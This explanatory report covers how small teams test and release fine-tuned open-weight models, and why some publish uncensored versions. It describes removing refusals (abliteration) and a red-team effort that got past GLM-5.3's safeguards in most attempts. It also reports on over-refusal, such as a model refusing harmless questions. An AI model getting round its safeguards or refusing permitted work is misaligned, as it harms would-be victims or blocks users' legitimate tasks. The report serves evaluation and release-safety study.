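| Task quality | 200 | conversations held back from training | which model's reply a reader prefers |
| Intended use | 100 | written by the founders | wrong, risky or indiscreet answers |

The base model in this comparison has to be the exact version they fine-tuned. If they use the pretrained version instead, almost any derivative will look safe. When testing harmful requests, they should leave out the standing instruction to act as a hotel assistant, because anyone who downloads the weights can leave it out too. They should include it when testing the hotel questions, since hotels will use it.

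The test for needless refusals catches a model that has become safer only by refusing more, as the tool-use model in Han and Takahashi's audit did. The founders can include the jammed-door question in their own 50 prompts, along with others that sound worse than they are, such as how to open a room safe after a guest forgets the code.

To test task quality, they need to set aside 200 of the 5,000 conversations before training, or the derivative could score well by memorising them. One founder shuffles each pair of replies, one from the base model and one from the derivative, and the other founder picks the better reply without knowing which model wrote it. If the models were equally good, the derivative would win about 100 of the 200 comparisons, with a standard deviation of about 7, so 120 wins would be good evidence of an improvement. If the derivative doesn't beat its base model, there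 is little reason to publish it, even if its safety scores are good.

No public benchmark covers the intended use, but the founders know from three years of messages what can go wrong. A guest might smell gas or ask whether the soup is safe for someone with a nut allergy, or a caller might ask which room a named woman is staying in. Some of the 100 prompts should check for leaks, because language models sometimes memorise training examples and real hotel conversations contain names and phone numbers. Only the founders have the training data, so only they can give the model the opening of a conversation it trained on and check whether it supplies the guest's details.

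### How many prompts are enough

Suppose the base model gives harmful answers to 3% of the harmful requests and the derivative to 9%. On 320 prompts, that is about 10 answers against 29. A different 320 prompts of the same kind would give somewhat different counts. The standard error measures how much the gap would typically vary:

√(0.03 × 0.97 / 320 + 0.09 × 0.91 / 320) ≈ 0.0186

The gap of 6 percentage points is about 3.2 standard errors. Researchers usually take a gap of two standard errors seriously, because chance alone produces one that big only about one time in twenty. With only 50 prompts, the standard error rises to 4.7 points, and the same gap is just 1.3 standard errors, which the founders could easily see by luck.

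If fine-tuning had tripled the rate of harmful answers, a test with 320 prompts would show a gap of at least two standard errors about nine times in ten, and a test with 50 prompts would do so roughly one time in four. The other three times, founders using the smaller test might conclude that nothing had changed.

Detecting smaller changes takes far more prompts. A small publisher would need about 1,500 to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a rise from 3% to 5%. Most of the increases that Vishnubhotla and colleagues measured after harmless fine-tuning were below two percentage points, so a 320-prompt test would usually miss them.

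The formula treats the two sets of answers as unrelated, which wastes information when both models answer the same prompts. The founders can get a more sensitive comparison by looking only at the prompts where the models differ. Say the derivative gave harmful answers to 21 prompts that the base model handled safely, and the reverse happened on 2. The difference is 19 and its standard error is √(21 + 2), or 4.8, so the gap is now about 4 standard errors. This requires no extra testing, but the founders need to keep the individual answers as well as the totals.

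If a model answers with some randomness, asking it each of 50 questions five times gives a steadier score on those questions, but only new questions would show how it handles others. Scores for individual topics can also rest on too few questions. SORRY-Bench, the set that Fraser and colleagues used, has 440 prompts, only ten for each of its 44 categories. A model could pass all ten in a category and still fail a quarter of such requests.

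A perfect score needs the same caution. If the derivative handles all 100 hotel prompts correctly, its true failure rate could still be close to 3%, because a model that fails 3% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing all 100 (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). At that rate, a hotel group with 1,000 such messages a month would get about 30 bad answers. As a rule of thumb, after n prompts without a failure, the true failure rate may be as high as 3/n.

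All these figures account only for chance in which prompts are in the set. HarmBench isn't a sample of what guests write, so a 9% score doesn't mean that 9% of hotel conversations go wrong. The base developer may also have trained its model on public prompts like these, which would make the base model look safer than it is. The results apply only to the model file that was tested. Scores vary with the random seed, so a retrained model needs a new test. A quantised copy needs one too, especially if it is heavily compressed. Fraser and colleagues cite work in which 2-bit copies were more vulnerable than 4-bit or 8-bit ones.

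### Who marks the answers

Most researchers use another language model to mark the answers. SORRY-Bench comes with a judge for this, a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on 2,640 answers that people had labelled. It runs on the same rented chip as the model under test, and Fraser and colleagues report 81% agreement with human markers after correcting for chance.

A judge's mistakes can distort both the measured rates of harmful answers and the gap between models. Suppose it misses one harmful answer in ten and wrongly flags 3% of the safe ones. If the true rates were 3% for the base model and 9% for the fine-tuned one, the measured rates would be 5.6% and 10.8%. The base model's rate would nearly double, and the gap would shrink from 6 percentage points to 5.2. Because most answers are safe, even a small rate of false alarms can produce more flags than the real failures do.

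So the founders should read every answer the judge flags, about 50, and perhaps 100 that it passes. If they find nothing wrong in those 100, up to 3% of the answers it passes may still be harmful, by the same rule of thumb, and that is as high as the base model's true rate. Reading all 640 answers to the harmful requests would take about three and a half hours at 20 seconds each, so for a test this small they may as well do that and use the judge as a check on their own reading.

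Reading the answers also catches useless or garbled ones that a judge may misclassify. Han and Takahashi's automatic scan found signs of garbled text in 1.6% of the answers from their small Llama models.

### Tools, costs and publishing the results

Small publishers can test their models with free software. Hugging Face's *Evaluate on the Hub* recommends LightEval, the company's library for testing language models, for custom models and tasks. The hub's evaluation team also maintains a guidebook, according to Hugging Face's *OpenEvals*. For people who don't want to set up a machine, skills.sh's *hugging-face-evaluation* describes a tool that runs custom tests on computers rented from Hugging Face, using LightEval or Inspect, another open library.

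At 300 tokens each, the 1,740 answers come to about 520,000 tokens. An 8-billion-parameter model that handles many prompts at once on a data-centre chip can produce at least 1,000 tokens a second, so generating the answers takes about nine minutes at most. Three hours should leave time to load the models, run the judge, repeat the tests with some randomness and fix mistakes. At an assumed $3 an hour, that costs $9.

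The tests demand more in people's time. On top of the three and a half hours for harmful requests, the founders need perhaps an hour and a half to check for needless refusals, three hours for the 200 pairs of hotel replies, and two for the intended-use answers. That makes ten hours, plus the time it takes to write 150 prompts. This is a lot for two people with a product to sell, and it makes the time pressure in Ajibode and colleagues' survey easy to understand. The founders can reuse the prompts for every later version, though.

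The results are worth little to others without the settings. Fraser and colleagues ran their models at two temperatures (the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next token), and their Llama derivatives gave more harmful answers on average at the higher one. Readers of the founders' card would need:

- the exact versions of both models, and their numerical precision
- the prompt sets, with the number of prompts in each
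- any standing instruction, the temperature and the number of repeats
- the judge, and how many answers a person read
- the counts themselves, such as 29 of 320, as well as percentages

The founders should publish most of their own prompts too, but keep the leak tests private if they contain real guests' details.

Hugging Face has made scores easier to find and compare. According to InfoQ's *Hugging Face Introduces Community Evals for Transparent Model Benchmarking* (2026), the Community Evals feature lets a benchmark's page host a leaderboard and automatically collect results from model pages. The system records every change. A separate project, Evaluation Cards, rates published results on signals such as completeness and reproducibility, and can pass results to Community Evals. These tools suit public benchmarks, so the founders' hotel tests will probably have to go on the model card, where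 a hotel owner is more likely to look.

### Tests that remain out of reach

Some of the gaps in testing are ordinary. Guests write in dozens of languages, but the founders can read answers in only two or three. Translation software helps with the rest, but it may hide that a reply was rude or ambiguous. Single prompts also don't show how a model behaves twenty messages into an argument about a refund. The founders can try a few long conversations by hand, but not enough to estimate how often the model responds badly.

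Expert tests of dangerous abilities are harder for small teams to run. The public test sets within their reach mostly measure either a model's willingness to help with harmful requests or its textbook knowledge. Han and Takahashi's five cyber sets hold 4,162 prompts, and their scores reflect whether a model goes along with a harmful request more than whether its help would work. Fraser and colleagues list the WMDP set, which covers biosecurity, chemistry and cybersecurity, but a good score on it doesn't show whether a novice could use the model to make a pathogen. To find that out, testers need biologists who can spot the missing step in a plausible protocol, and usually a comparison with people who have only a search engine. Testing cyber skill properly means letting the model attack practice systems in an isolated network that somebody has to build and watch.

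Base-model developers with more staff do some of this. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a fully open multilingual model, goes through safety benchmarks and then a manual evaluation that can block a release. Its developers also give independent testers early access, including to copies that don't refuse requests.

The hotel model doesn't need such tests. Booking conversations contain no virology, so if the fine-tuned model can explain how to grow a dangerous organism, the base model almost certainly can too, and anyone can already download the base model. The founders are relying on the base developer to have checked for this, and they can say so on the model card.

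A team needs different tests when fine-tuning might add a dangerous ability. This can happen when it trains a model on laboratory protocols or working exploits, distils a much stronger model into a small one, or trains a capable model to operate hacking tools by itself. The team can start cheaply by giving the base model and the derivative the same public knowledge test. On 1,000 questions, a rise from 50% to 56% correct is about 2.7 standard errors, which is too large to attribute to chance. An unchanged score is weaker evidence that fine-tuning added no dangerous ability, because a model can get better at carrying out a task without learning new facts. If the score rises, or if the training data was meant to teach the dangerous skill, the team needs an outside expert before it uploads anything.

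## How do small teams decide what to release, and in what form?

Once the hotel founders have tested their model, they have to decide whether and how to publish it. They could upload the weights for anyone to download, or choose one of five other options. The options differ most in what the founders could still do if they later found a fault.

### Six forms of release

| Form | What the publisher still controls afterwards | Can the publisher undo it? |
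|---|---|---|
| Full weights | the license terms, and little else | no |
| Adapter only | the same | no |
| Gated weights | who gets a copy from the hub | only for people who have not downloaded yet |
| Hosted service, no weights | who uses the model, with which filters, in which version | yes, for all future use |
| Paper without the model | the weights, though not the method | not for the method |
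| Nothing | everything | yes, by publishing later |

A publisher can delete a model's page but not the copies on other people's computers. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes the release of advanced open-weight models as having "no undo button". Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a developer can open a closed model at any time but cannot reverse an open release. A team that isn't sure can therefore start with a more closed form and lose only time.

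Publishing an adapter alone does little to restrict use if the base model is free to download. Users of the hotel adapter can download the base model it needs and end up with the same product. The main difference is that they have to get the base model separately, under its developer's terms.

A team can gate a download by asking users to click to accept a policy, or by approving each person individually. *Apertus 1.5* uses a gated download that records each person's assent to the use policy. That record may help in a dispute, but a click doesn't keep out anyone who is willing to lie. Individual approval is stricter, but it takes somebody's time, and a single approved user can defeat it by uploading the file elsewhere.

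A hosted service gives the founders far more control. They could keep logs, block an abusive customer and fix a fault for every hotel on the same day. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) notes that nobody can do these things for a model that runs on someone else's machine. Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2023) has since been expanded to cover modifiers, and asks them to add content filters and output restrictions suited to the intended use. These safeguards work reliably only where the modifier runs the model.

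If the founders hosted the model, hotels would have to send them guests' messages, and some hotels chose a local model to avoid that. Hosting would also cost about $2,200 a month for one rented chip, assuming $3 an hour, while uploading the weights to a hub costs next to nothing. Small teams thus have a financial reason to release the weights, even though they can't reverse that choice.

Researchers can also describe a model without publishing it. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a study of whether probes can detect truth inside language models, comes with code and summary results but no weights or adapters. A reader with enough skill may still be able to rebuild the model from the paper.

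A team can also combine these forms in stages. The founders might host the model for three hotels, read the logs for a month and then publish the weights. They would need to test again before publishing, because results from a hosted model with a filter don't show how the weights behave without it. Tse and colleagues want developers to repeat the affected tests whenever the form of release changes.

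The form of release also doesn't determine how many people can use a model. Solaiman and colleagues distinguish release from access, which depends on cost, skill and software. In early 2025 they estimated that the chips needed to run DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, cost at least $256,000. The hotel model runs on a laptop when quantised, so if its weights are published, many more people can run it than can run DeepSeek-V3.

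### What would the release add?

The base model is already public, so a modifier rarely creates an entirely new danger. The usual way to account for this is to estimate marginal risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review for governments, defines marginal risk as how much a release increases risk to society beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose.

Suppose 1,000 people would like to break into small companies' websites, and 20 of them can do it with the tools now available. If a new model raises that number to 22, its marginal risk is the harm done by two more attackers. In general, it is

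N × (q₁ − q₀) × h

where N is the number of people who would try, q₀ and q₁ are the shares who would succeed without and with the release, and h is the average harm each one does. Hardly anyone can put real numbers into this. It is still useful because it makes a team ask who gains an ability they didn't have before.

For a derivative, q₀ has to include people who would use the base model or derivatives already on the hub, and people who could make the modification themselves. The answer varies widely among three releases that all count as fine-tuned models.

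**The hotel support model** gives almost no extra help to someone planning a crime. Even if fine-tuning has weakened its refusals, that person can probably already find an uncensored model of similar ability. The new risks are more ordinary, such as leaked guest details and bad answers about allergies, so the founders should spend more effort on leak and intended-use tests than on bomb-making prompts. If the model fails the leak tests, releasing an adapter instead of full weights won't help, because an adapter can memorise personal details too. The founders would have to remove those details from the training data and train again.

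**A security-testing model**, such as a capable base model trained to find weaknesses in websites and operate the tools that exploit them, is harder to judge. Tse and colleagues sort potential misusers into ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced actors. Well-resourced actors gain little from the release because they could have trained such a model themselves, but ordinary users gain a professional team's work by downloading one file. The team should also measure what the model can do with its refusals removed, since others can remove them after release.

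The same model would help defenders, who can run it on their own systems without sending their weaknesses to an outside company. That is a reason to give it to known security firms first, through a hosted service or individually approved downloads. Microsoft controls a comparable model more tightly. According to its *MAI-Cyber-1-Flash Model Card*, Microsoft added guardrails to monitor and control how people use the model inside a larger security system. A three-person startup can also monitor and control use, though it will have fewer people to read the logs.

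**An image adapter of a real person** adds the least general ability and may do the most harm. Suppose someone trains one on a few dozen photographs of a former classmate. The base image model could already draw a convincing stranger, but a harasser needs the adapter to draw her. The thousands of other adapters on Civitai don't reduce this risk, because they show other people. Anyone with the photographs could train another adapter, but publishing one saves them the trouble and makes it available to people who have no photographs. Solaiman and colleagues describe people using deepfake apps built on image models to make sexual images without consent, with minors among both the users and the victims. Without the person's consent, the sensible decision is not to publish the adapter.

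If she does consent, perhaps for an advertising campaign, a hosted service still protects her better than releasing the adapter would. The operator can refuse sexual requests, but anyone with the adapter can load it onto another image model without such limits.

Teams that modify open models sometimes compare their version with existing ones only when judging harm. If a new version adds little risk because ten similar ones exist, it probably also adds little benefit. Even a small new risk, such as one leaked phone number, can then outweigh that benefit. Tse and colleagues ask developers to weigh added risk against added benefit when making this kind of decision.

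### Can negligible risks add up?

The main objection to judging releases by marginal risk is that each publisher may add only a little risk while the total keeps growing. The previous edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warns that adding one minor marginal risk after another indefinitely could lead to the release of an unacceptably dangerous technology.

The arithmetic is simple. Each publisher compares its model with what was available the day before, so if qₖ is the share of would-be attackers who can succeed after the k-th release, the increases add up like this:

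(q₁ − q₀) + (q₂ − q₁) + … + (qₙ − qₙ₋₁) = qₙ − q₀

In the website example, 20 people in 1,000 could do damage at the start. If 40 releases in a row each add two more, the number reaches 100. The first release raises the number by a tenth and the last by only about a fiftieth, so later publishers can more easily call their contribution negligible, even though each release adds as many attackers as the first.

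Defenders of marginal risk can reply that only real increases in risk add up. A thousand hotel models that give attackers nothing new add no risk in total, and most derivatives are probably like this. The 2025 report also argues that measuring marginal risk keeps restrictions in proportion to the risk. Without that measure, the founders would be answerable for everything the base model can do, and almost nobody could publish a derivative.

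I think that reply works for the hotel model but not for the security model, where each release may add a little. Someone has to compare each new security model with what was available on a fixed earlier date, as well as with what was available just before its release. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers periodically review whether the cumulative trend has changed the threshold for release. A two-person team can compare its model with last year's best public one, but it can't track every release on the hub, which base developers and hubs are better placed to do.

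A related mistake is to count models that haven't been published yet. If five teams each have an unpublished security model, and each reasons that the other four will publish anyway, all five may publish something that none of them would have released alone. The baseline should include only models that are already public. By that standard, the first team to publish a dangerous modification adds a lot and the tenth adds very little.

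### Alpaca: the recipe first, then the weights

Few small teams publish their reasons for a release. In the survey by Ajibode and colleagues, only 22% of publishers said they fully documented more than 80% of their models, and 18% said that uncertainty about what was safe or appropriate to disclose often or always hindered documentation. The release decisions that are documented are not a representative sample, because they were recorded only when the publisher was prominent or something went wrong. Several of these publishers were also large companies or had the backing of one.

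*Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023), an early and unusually open explanation from a group at Stanford, describes fine-tuning Meta's LLaMA 7B on 52,000 instructions and answers generated with OpenAI's text-davinci-003. The data cost less than $500 and the training less than $100. OpenAI offered text-davinci-003 only as a hosted service, so Alpaca also shows that hosting doesn't fully protect a model, because outsiders who can't copy the weights can still buy enough answers to train an imitation.

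For the main test, the five student authors compared answers from Alpaca and text-davinci-003 without knowing which model had written each one. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and text-davinci-003 won 89. The team also tried Alpaca interactively and reported that it produced toxic language, stereotypes and invented facts, such as the wrong capital for Tanzania. They published no safety benchmark and wrote that they had not designed adequate safety measures for general use.

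The team made the release decision itself and explained it in two steps. First, it acknowledged that publishing the training recipe would show bad actors what was feasible, but said it might also prompt researchers to work on defences, and judged that the benefits to research outweighed the risk. Second, it argued that because the recipe was public and simple, releasing the data, code and weights would add "minimal further risk". This marginal-risk argument is sound as far as it goes, since anyone with $600 could have followed the recipe. But the recipe was public only because the team had published it, so the whole case depends on the first step, for which the team gave reasons but no estimate of the risks or benefits.

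On the day of the announcement, the team published the recipe, the data and an interactive demo. It held back the weights while it asked Meta for guidance, because LLaMA's license allowed only non-commercial use. The demo had a content filter, a statistical watermark in the model's output and terms of use. The team later shut it down, citing hosting costs and the filter's inadequacies, and said the demo had mostly served its purpose. The demo was the only part of the release with safeguards. The team couldn't have recalled the recipe, and the filter wouldn't have applied to a model someone else built from it.

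### WizardLM-2: a test after the upload

In April 2024 a team of Microsoft researchers in China published WizardLM-2, a derivative of Mistral's Mixtral-8x22B, and withdrew it within hours. According to a news report excerpted on Slashdot, Microsoft required its Deployment Safety Board to approve every model before publication, after testing whether it could do harmful things such as producing violent or disturbing content. The researchers had uploaded the model without that step. Windows Report's *Microsoft's efforts to take down the unrefined WizardLM 2 go in vain* (2024) quotes their apology, which explained that they had "accidentally missed" toxicity testing because they hadn't released a model for a while and were unfamiliar with the new process.

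The researchers chose to release the model, but Microsoft deleted it because it had not had the safety test that company rules required. By then other people had copies. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reports that several of them had re-uploaded the model to GitHub and Hugging Face, which kept it available despite the deletion.

OctoAI, a company that sold access to hosted models, kept serving WizardLM-2 and had the testing firm Vijil run the kind of toxicity test that had been missing. WizardLM-2 scored 98.33 out of 100, where higher is better, and the Mixtral model it came from scored 89.46, according to OctoAI's *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B*. Most of that gain would be expected from instruction training, because the Mixtral model had only been pretrained.

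A fairer comparison is with Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, an ordinary instruction-trained model. OctoAI gives it 92.93 overall, but this looks like a mistake, because the other two overall scores are plain averages of nine test results and its nine results average 98.5. On these tests, WizardLM-2 was about as inoffensive as a normal chatbot. Only 50 of the 9,900 prompts were adversarial attacks, and WizardLM-2 failed two of them, so the results are weak evidence about determined misuse. OctoAI also had a commercial interest in a good score.

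The model might well have passed Microsoft's review, in which case withdrawing it protected nobody, and if it was dangerous, the withdrawal came too late. A team benefits from a safety test only if it runs the test before uploading the model. For a small team, the practical safeguard may be just a checklist that a second person has to sign.

### R1 1776: testing the change and missing the rest

Perplexity, an AI search startup, released R1 1776 on 18 February 2025, according to TestingCatalog's *Perplexity AI unlocks R1 1776 for developers with open source release*. It is a derivative of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that evaded political questions or answered them with the Communist Party's position. Perplexity's stated reason was partly commercial. Neowin's *Perplexity releases open-source R1 1776 reasoning model without China censorship* reports that the company found R1 less helpful for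 financial questions, such as what effects a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would have.

Perplexity had experts list about 300 censored topics, then trained a classifier to find questions on those topics among prompts that users had allowed the company to use. This produced 40,000 prompts in several languages, which Perplexity paired with new answers and used for fine-tuning. The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1* notes that the company did not disclose where the new answers came from. This omission is significant because those answers determine whether the model became more accurate or only acquired a different political slant.

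Perplexity's model card, *R1 1776*, reports two kinds of test. Human annotators and language models judged whether R1 1776 evaded more than 1,000 questions on sensitive subjects, and standard benchmarks checked that its maths and reasoning were as good as before. The card also describes the model as unbiased and accurate. It reports no test of how the model responds to harmful requests, although the fine-tuning had taught the model to answer questions it used to decline. Perplexity published the full weights and offered the model through its hosted service.

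Others then ran some of the missing tests. *R1dacted* (2025) put 10,030 prompts that R1 had censored to Perplexity's hosted version, which censored none of them. But of two language models that judged the answers for factual accuracy, one accepted 42% and the other 38%. The exact figures don't deserve much weight, because these judges make mistakes and the questions were politically contentious, but they are low enough to show that a model can answer a question without answering it correctly. The card's main test measured only whether the model answered.

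Microsoft published *MAI-DS-R1*, its own derivative of R1, that April. It is a useful comparison because the starting model and the main aim were the same. Microsoft trained it on about 350,000 examples covering topics with reported biases, plus 110,000 examples on safety and refusing harmful requests. The company tested it with 3,300 prompts on blocked topics in eleven languages and 320 harmful queries from HarmBench, the same number as in the hotel founders' test plan.

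| | R1 1776 | MAI-DS-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety examples in training | none mentioned | 110,000 |
| Test of blocked topics | over 1,000 prompts | 3,300 prompts |
| Test of harmful requests | none reported | 320 prompts |
| Test of maths and reasoning | yes | yes |

Microsoft reported that its model and R1 1776 answered equally many of the blocked questions, and that its own produced less harmful content than either R1 1776 or the original R1. It also found that R1 1776 had become significantly worse at a set of maths problems in Chinese, a decline Perplexity missed when it reported that the model's reasoning was unchanged. Microsoft was comparing its own product with a rival's, so an independent test would be better evidence. Even so, the comparison suggests that Perplexity could have removed the censorship and improved the refusals at the same time, and the 320 harmful prompts would have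 cost a company of its size almost nothing.

### Caution, and rules set by somebody else

Z.AI, a Chinese developer of base models, released GLM-5.3 in stages. Tse and colleagues, some of whom work there, report that the company cited the risk of harmful uses and first let vetted security partners evaluate the model in controlled settings. It then widened access and offered a hosted service, and published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations. This is the developer's own account, and it doesn't describe any faults the partners found, so it is hard to tell how much the delay achieved. The order of the steps is still useful to a small team, which could follow it with two or three trusted testers.

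Individual researchers differ too. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, released the derivatives that a fixed rule had selected, except five made from Gemma-2-27B. Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025), in *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, answered a conference checklist question about safeguards for responsible release with "we are not the police", though they also stated that they released no new models or data with the paper.

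In medicine, the base developer's license seems to shape the form of release at least as much as any judgement about patients. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (2026) lists the access conditions for 22 models as of June 2026. BioMistral-7B, a medical derivative of a permissively licensed Mistral model, was an open download. Meditron, OpenBioLLM, Med42 and HuatuoGPT-o1, derived from models with custom licenses, required users to accept terms first. Some listed models with custom licenses also required an access request. Access conditions differed even though a wrong dose is equally dangerous from any of these models.

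## Why do some teams publish models with the safeguards removed, and can such models be withdrawn?

The hotel founders might weaken their model's refusals by accident, but others do it on purpose and advertise the result. Removing refusals is cheap, and automated tools now do it. People who publish uncensored models say that refusals obstruct legitimate work and that users should decide for themselves what to ask. Critics accept some of this but object mainly to putting such models where anyone can download them, partly because nobody can reliably withdraw a popular model.

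### Who makes uncensored models

The fullest count of these models is in 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), which covers January 2024 to early March 2026. The company searched Hugging Face for 55 terms, some of them Chinese or Japanese, and checked every upload by 15 prolific publishers. OpenAI's GPT-5 sorted the resulting 17,727 candidates and rejected 30% as false matches. The rest included 3,471 original uncensored models and 8,164 compressed copies, mostly quantised versions that can run on a laptop.

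At least 1,055 accounts produced the originals, and 61% of those accounts published only one. Copying is much more concentrated, with three redistributors making 52% of the copies. One of the three describes himself as part of another's team, so they may be only two groups. The largest, mradermacher, takes requests from the public. The smallest, a student in Cyprus, has converted more than 26,000 models, of which 10a Labs counted 364, or about 1.4%, as uncensored (10a Labs gives 6%, which doesn't fit its own numbers). He converts nearly everything, and the uncensored models are a by-product of that.

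Production jumped after an automated tool appeared in November 2025, from about 89 originals a month over the previous 22 months to about 338 a month over the next four and a half. The tool accounted for only about half of the new models, so output by other methods was probably rising as well.

All these figures are approximate. A keyword search misses models whose publishers didn't label them as uncensored, and 10a Labs did not check GPT-5's sorting against human judgement. It also counted pages on the hub, so a model that nobody ever ran counts as much as one with a million users. Models labelled uncensored may also still refuse some unsafe requests. In a 2025 study by Sokhansanj, which 10a Labs cites, uncensored models complied with 74.1% of such requests.

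### The publishers' case

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops one of the automated tools, calls refusal training "censorship". He says removing it "turns a model into an answering machine" in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an article for the AI publication Transformer. He adds that a model without safeguards need not serve any bad purpose. He also says most of the demand comes from legitimate research, according to *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese summary of the article.

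Security work is the publishers' best example. Companies pay testers to break into their systems and report how they did it. A tester may need a working program that exploits a flaw, and a criminal can type exactly the same request. A model that refuses both is useless to the tester. The startup Abliteration, which sells access to uncensored models, complains on its website, *Unrestricted AI API + Enterprise Policy Gateway*, of "refusal theater that blocks legitimate work".

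The complaint has some basis. When Anthropic, which develops the closed Claude models, released Fable 5 in June 2026, many customers objected that it refused harmless questions about cybersecurity and biology (Wright, 2026, *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*). Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, criticises the free distribution of uncensored models, but he also considers them useful to people who investigate vulnerabilities, according to 何.

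Safeguards can also get in the way of fiction and research. A crime writer may want a convincing poisoner, but a model trained to avoid the subject may respond with a lecture. Researchers building a filter for threats or scams need thousands of examples, which most models refuse to write. Abliteration advertises its service for generating such examples.

These examples reflect a more general claim that the user should decide what a model may do. Abliteration's slogan is "AI that does what you allow and nothing you don’t." A base developer chooses refusals to suit its own country, customers and lawyers, and people elsewhere may reasonably want different ones. Most readers would accept this for the political evasions that Perplexity trained out of DeepSeek-R1. It is harder to accept for ransomware than for a gruesome story, because the story mostly affects the person who asks for it, while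 ransomware has a victim who gets no say in what the user allows.

Finally, publishers can say that anyone could remove the refusals anyway. This is the marginal-risk argument again, and it depends on who "anyone" is.

### What people use the models for

Weidmann's claim about legitimate demand is hard to check because the companies behind open-weight models do not know how people use them, as Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) points out. Researchers have had to look for evidence of use elsewhere, mainly in public software.

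10a Labs found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that use or recommend an uncensored model. It classed 411, or 25%, as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous. General chatbots were the largest group, at 37%, followed by cybersecurity tools and document-processing software at 16% each. Another 92 applications were for sexual role-play or stories.

The study had no category for harmless applications, so a program that summarises invoices would count as ambiguous. Its "malicious" category was also broad, covering hacking, fraud and malware, but also content that specifically exploits the lack of safeguards, which could include some legal adult fiction. Some developers may have chosen an uncensored model because it was the easiest option, although 10a Labs treats every such choice as deliberate. Dolphin, which 30% of the applications use, is a family of uncensored models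 that people can install with a single command through Ollama, a popular program for running models at home. Most of the projects are also small, with an average of about seven "stars", GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark.

In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) looked more directly at criminal use. They started with 1,218 known uncensored models and a set of labelled datasets, then mapped which models and datasets 17,104 models on Hugging Face were built from. A program used these links to predict which other models were uncensored. It identified 11,598, and all 84 that the researchers picked at random and tested were uncensored. By the statistical rule of three, up to about 3.6% of the predictions could still be wrong.

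Lin and colleagues' total is more than three times the number of original models that 10a Labs found, largely because it includes compressed copies and any model without proper safeguards, even if nobody had removed them. Their most downloaded example, with more than 19 million downloads, is Mistral-7B-v0.1, a pretrained model that was released without moderation.

Their evidence of misuse is more informative than the total. They searched seven directories of AI tools and found 52 web applications running on uncensored models. These offered services such as hacking help, malicious code and erotic role-play, some of it involving children. One service reportedly had more than 14,000 active users, many paying $19.99 a month. The researchers also found 32 listings about uncensored models on three underground forums, where experienced members were teaching newcomers to build cheap substitutes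 for the chatbots that criminals sell.

So criminals do use these models and share advice about them. We can't tell from thirty-two listings how common this is, or whether a model let anyone commit a crime they couldn't have committed otherwise.

### Individual ability and mass distribution

In response to the argument that "anyone could do it anyway", Woodward agrees that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but says that offering the finished models to everyone is different. Stokel-Walker quotes him calling a hub full of these models "a natural magnet for the bad guys".

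To illustrate the disagreement, suppose 1,000 people want help with ransomware. Fifty could remove a model's refusals themselves, and 400 could download and run a model with the refusals already removed. Publishing such a model gives 350 more people access to one. If an automated tool raises the 50 to 300, publishing adds only 100 people, and the publisher has a much better excuse, which is that people could have removed the refusals themselves. The tool's developer can't use that excuse, because the tool enabled 250 more people to remove them.

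Removing safeguards used to take time and deep expertise, according to Michigan Public, but became much easier in the months before May 2026. Convenience still seems to matter, however. 10a Labs found that developers created about 30 applications a month with uncensored models in mid-2024 and 140 to 188 a month by late 2025. The growth sped up in mid-2025, when Ollama made the models easier to install and before the automated tool multiplied the supply. AI software of every kind was probably growing at the time, so the timing is at most weak evidence that easier installation caused the increase. If it did, a ready-made copy reaches many people who would never have made their own.

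The first uncensored version of a very capable model adds more than another uncensored version of an old one. In the Anthropic report *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that Z.AI's GLM-5.3 could build complete cyberattack programs by itself. In one test, it exploited known browser flaws in 12% of attempts.

*AI's 'Abliteration' Problem Is Bigger Than China* (Wright, 2026) describes how Anthropic's researchers removed GLM-5.3's refusals and ran three public tests of how well a model turns down dangerous requests. Scores fell from about 90% to 3%, 2% and 12%, with no significant loss of ability. Removing the refusals was only one of various simple techniques the researchers used, which got past the safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Attackers without an uncensored copy therefore had other ways to get past the safeguards,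 so a copy would help them less than the drop in scores suggests.

Anthropic competes with Z.AI and keeps its own weights private, so it has an interest in concluding that GLM-5.3 is unsafe. Fasano and colleagues do acknowledge that the same abilities can help defenders, but that leaves open whether defenders need a public download to get them.

Teams often don't publish models with the safeguards removed, because they can instead give access only to security firms they have vetted. But students, hobbyists and small firms without credentials would often lose out under that arrangement. 何 reports that Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, nevertheless thinks the possible benefits of removing safeguards don't outweigh the risks, partly because the publisher loses control of the model once it is released.

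Andrew Arditi, whose research helped establish how refusals work inside a model, told Stokel-Walker that he feels "a bit torn". He would like researchers to look for a middle ground between models that their developers control completely and models with almost no limits. The hotel founders could do this on a small scale. If their base model won't explain how a porter opens a jammed door, they can add some examples of harmless questions that sound suspicious, each with a helpful answer, and test the result. Starting from an uncensored model would also fix the refusal, but the booking assistant they supply to hotels would then help with ransomware too.

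### Companies that sell access

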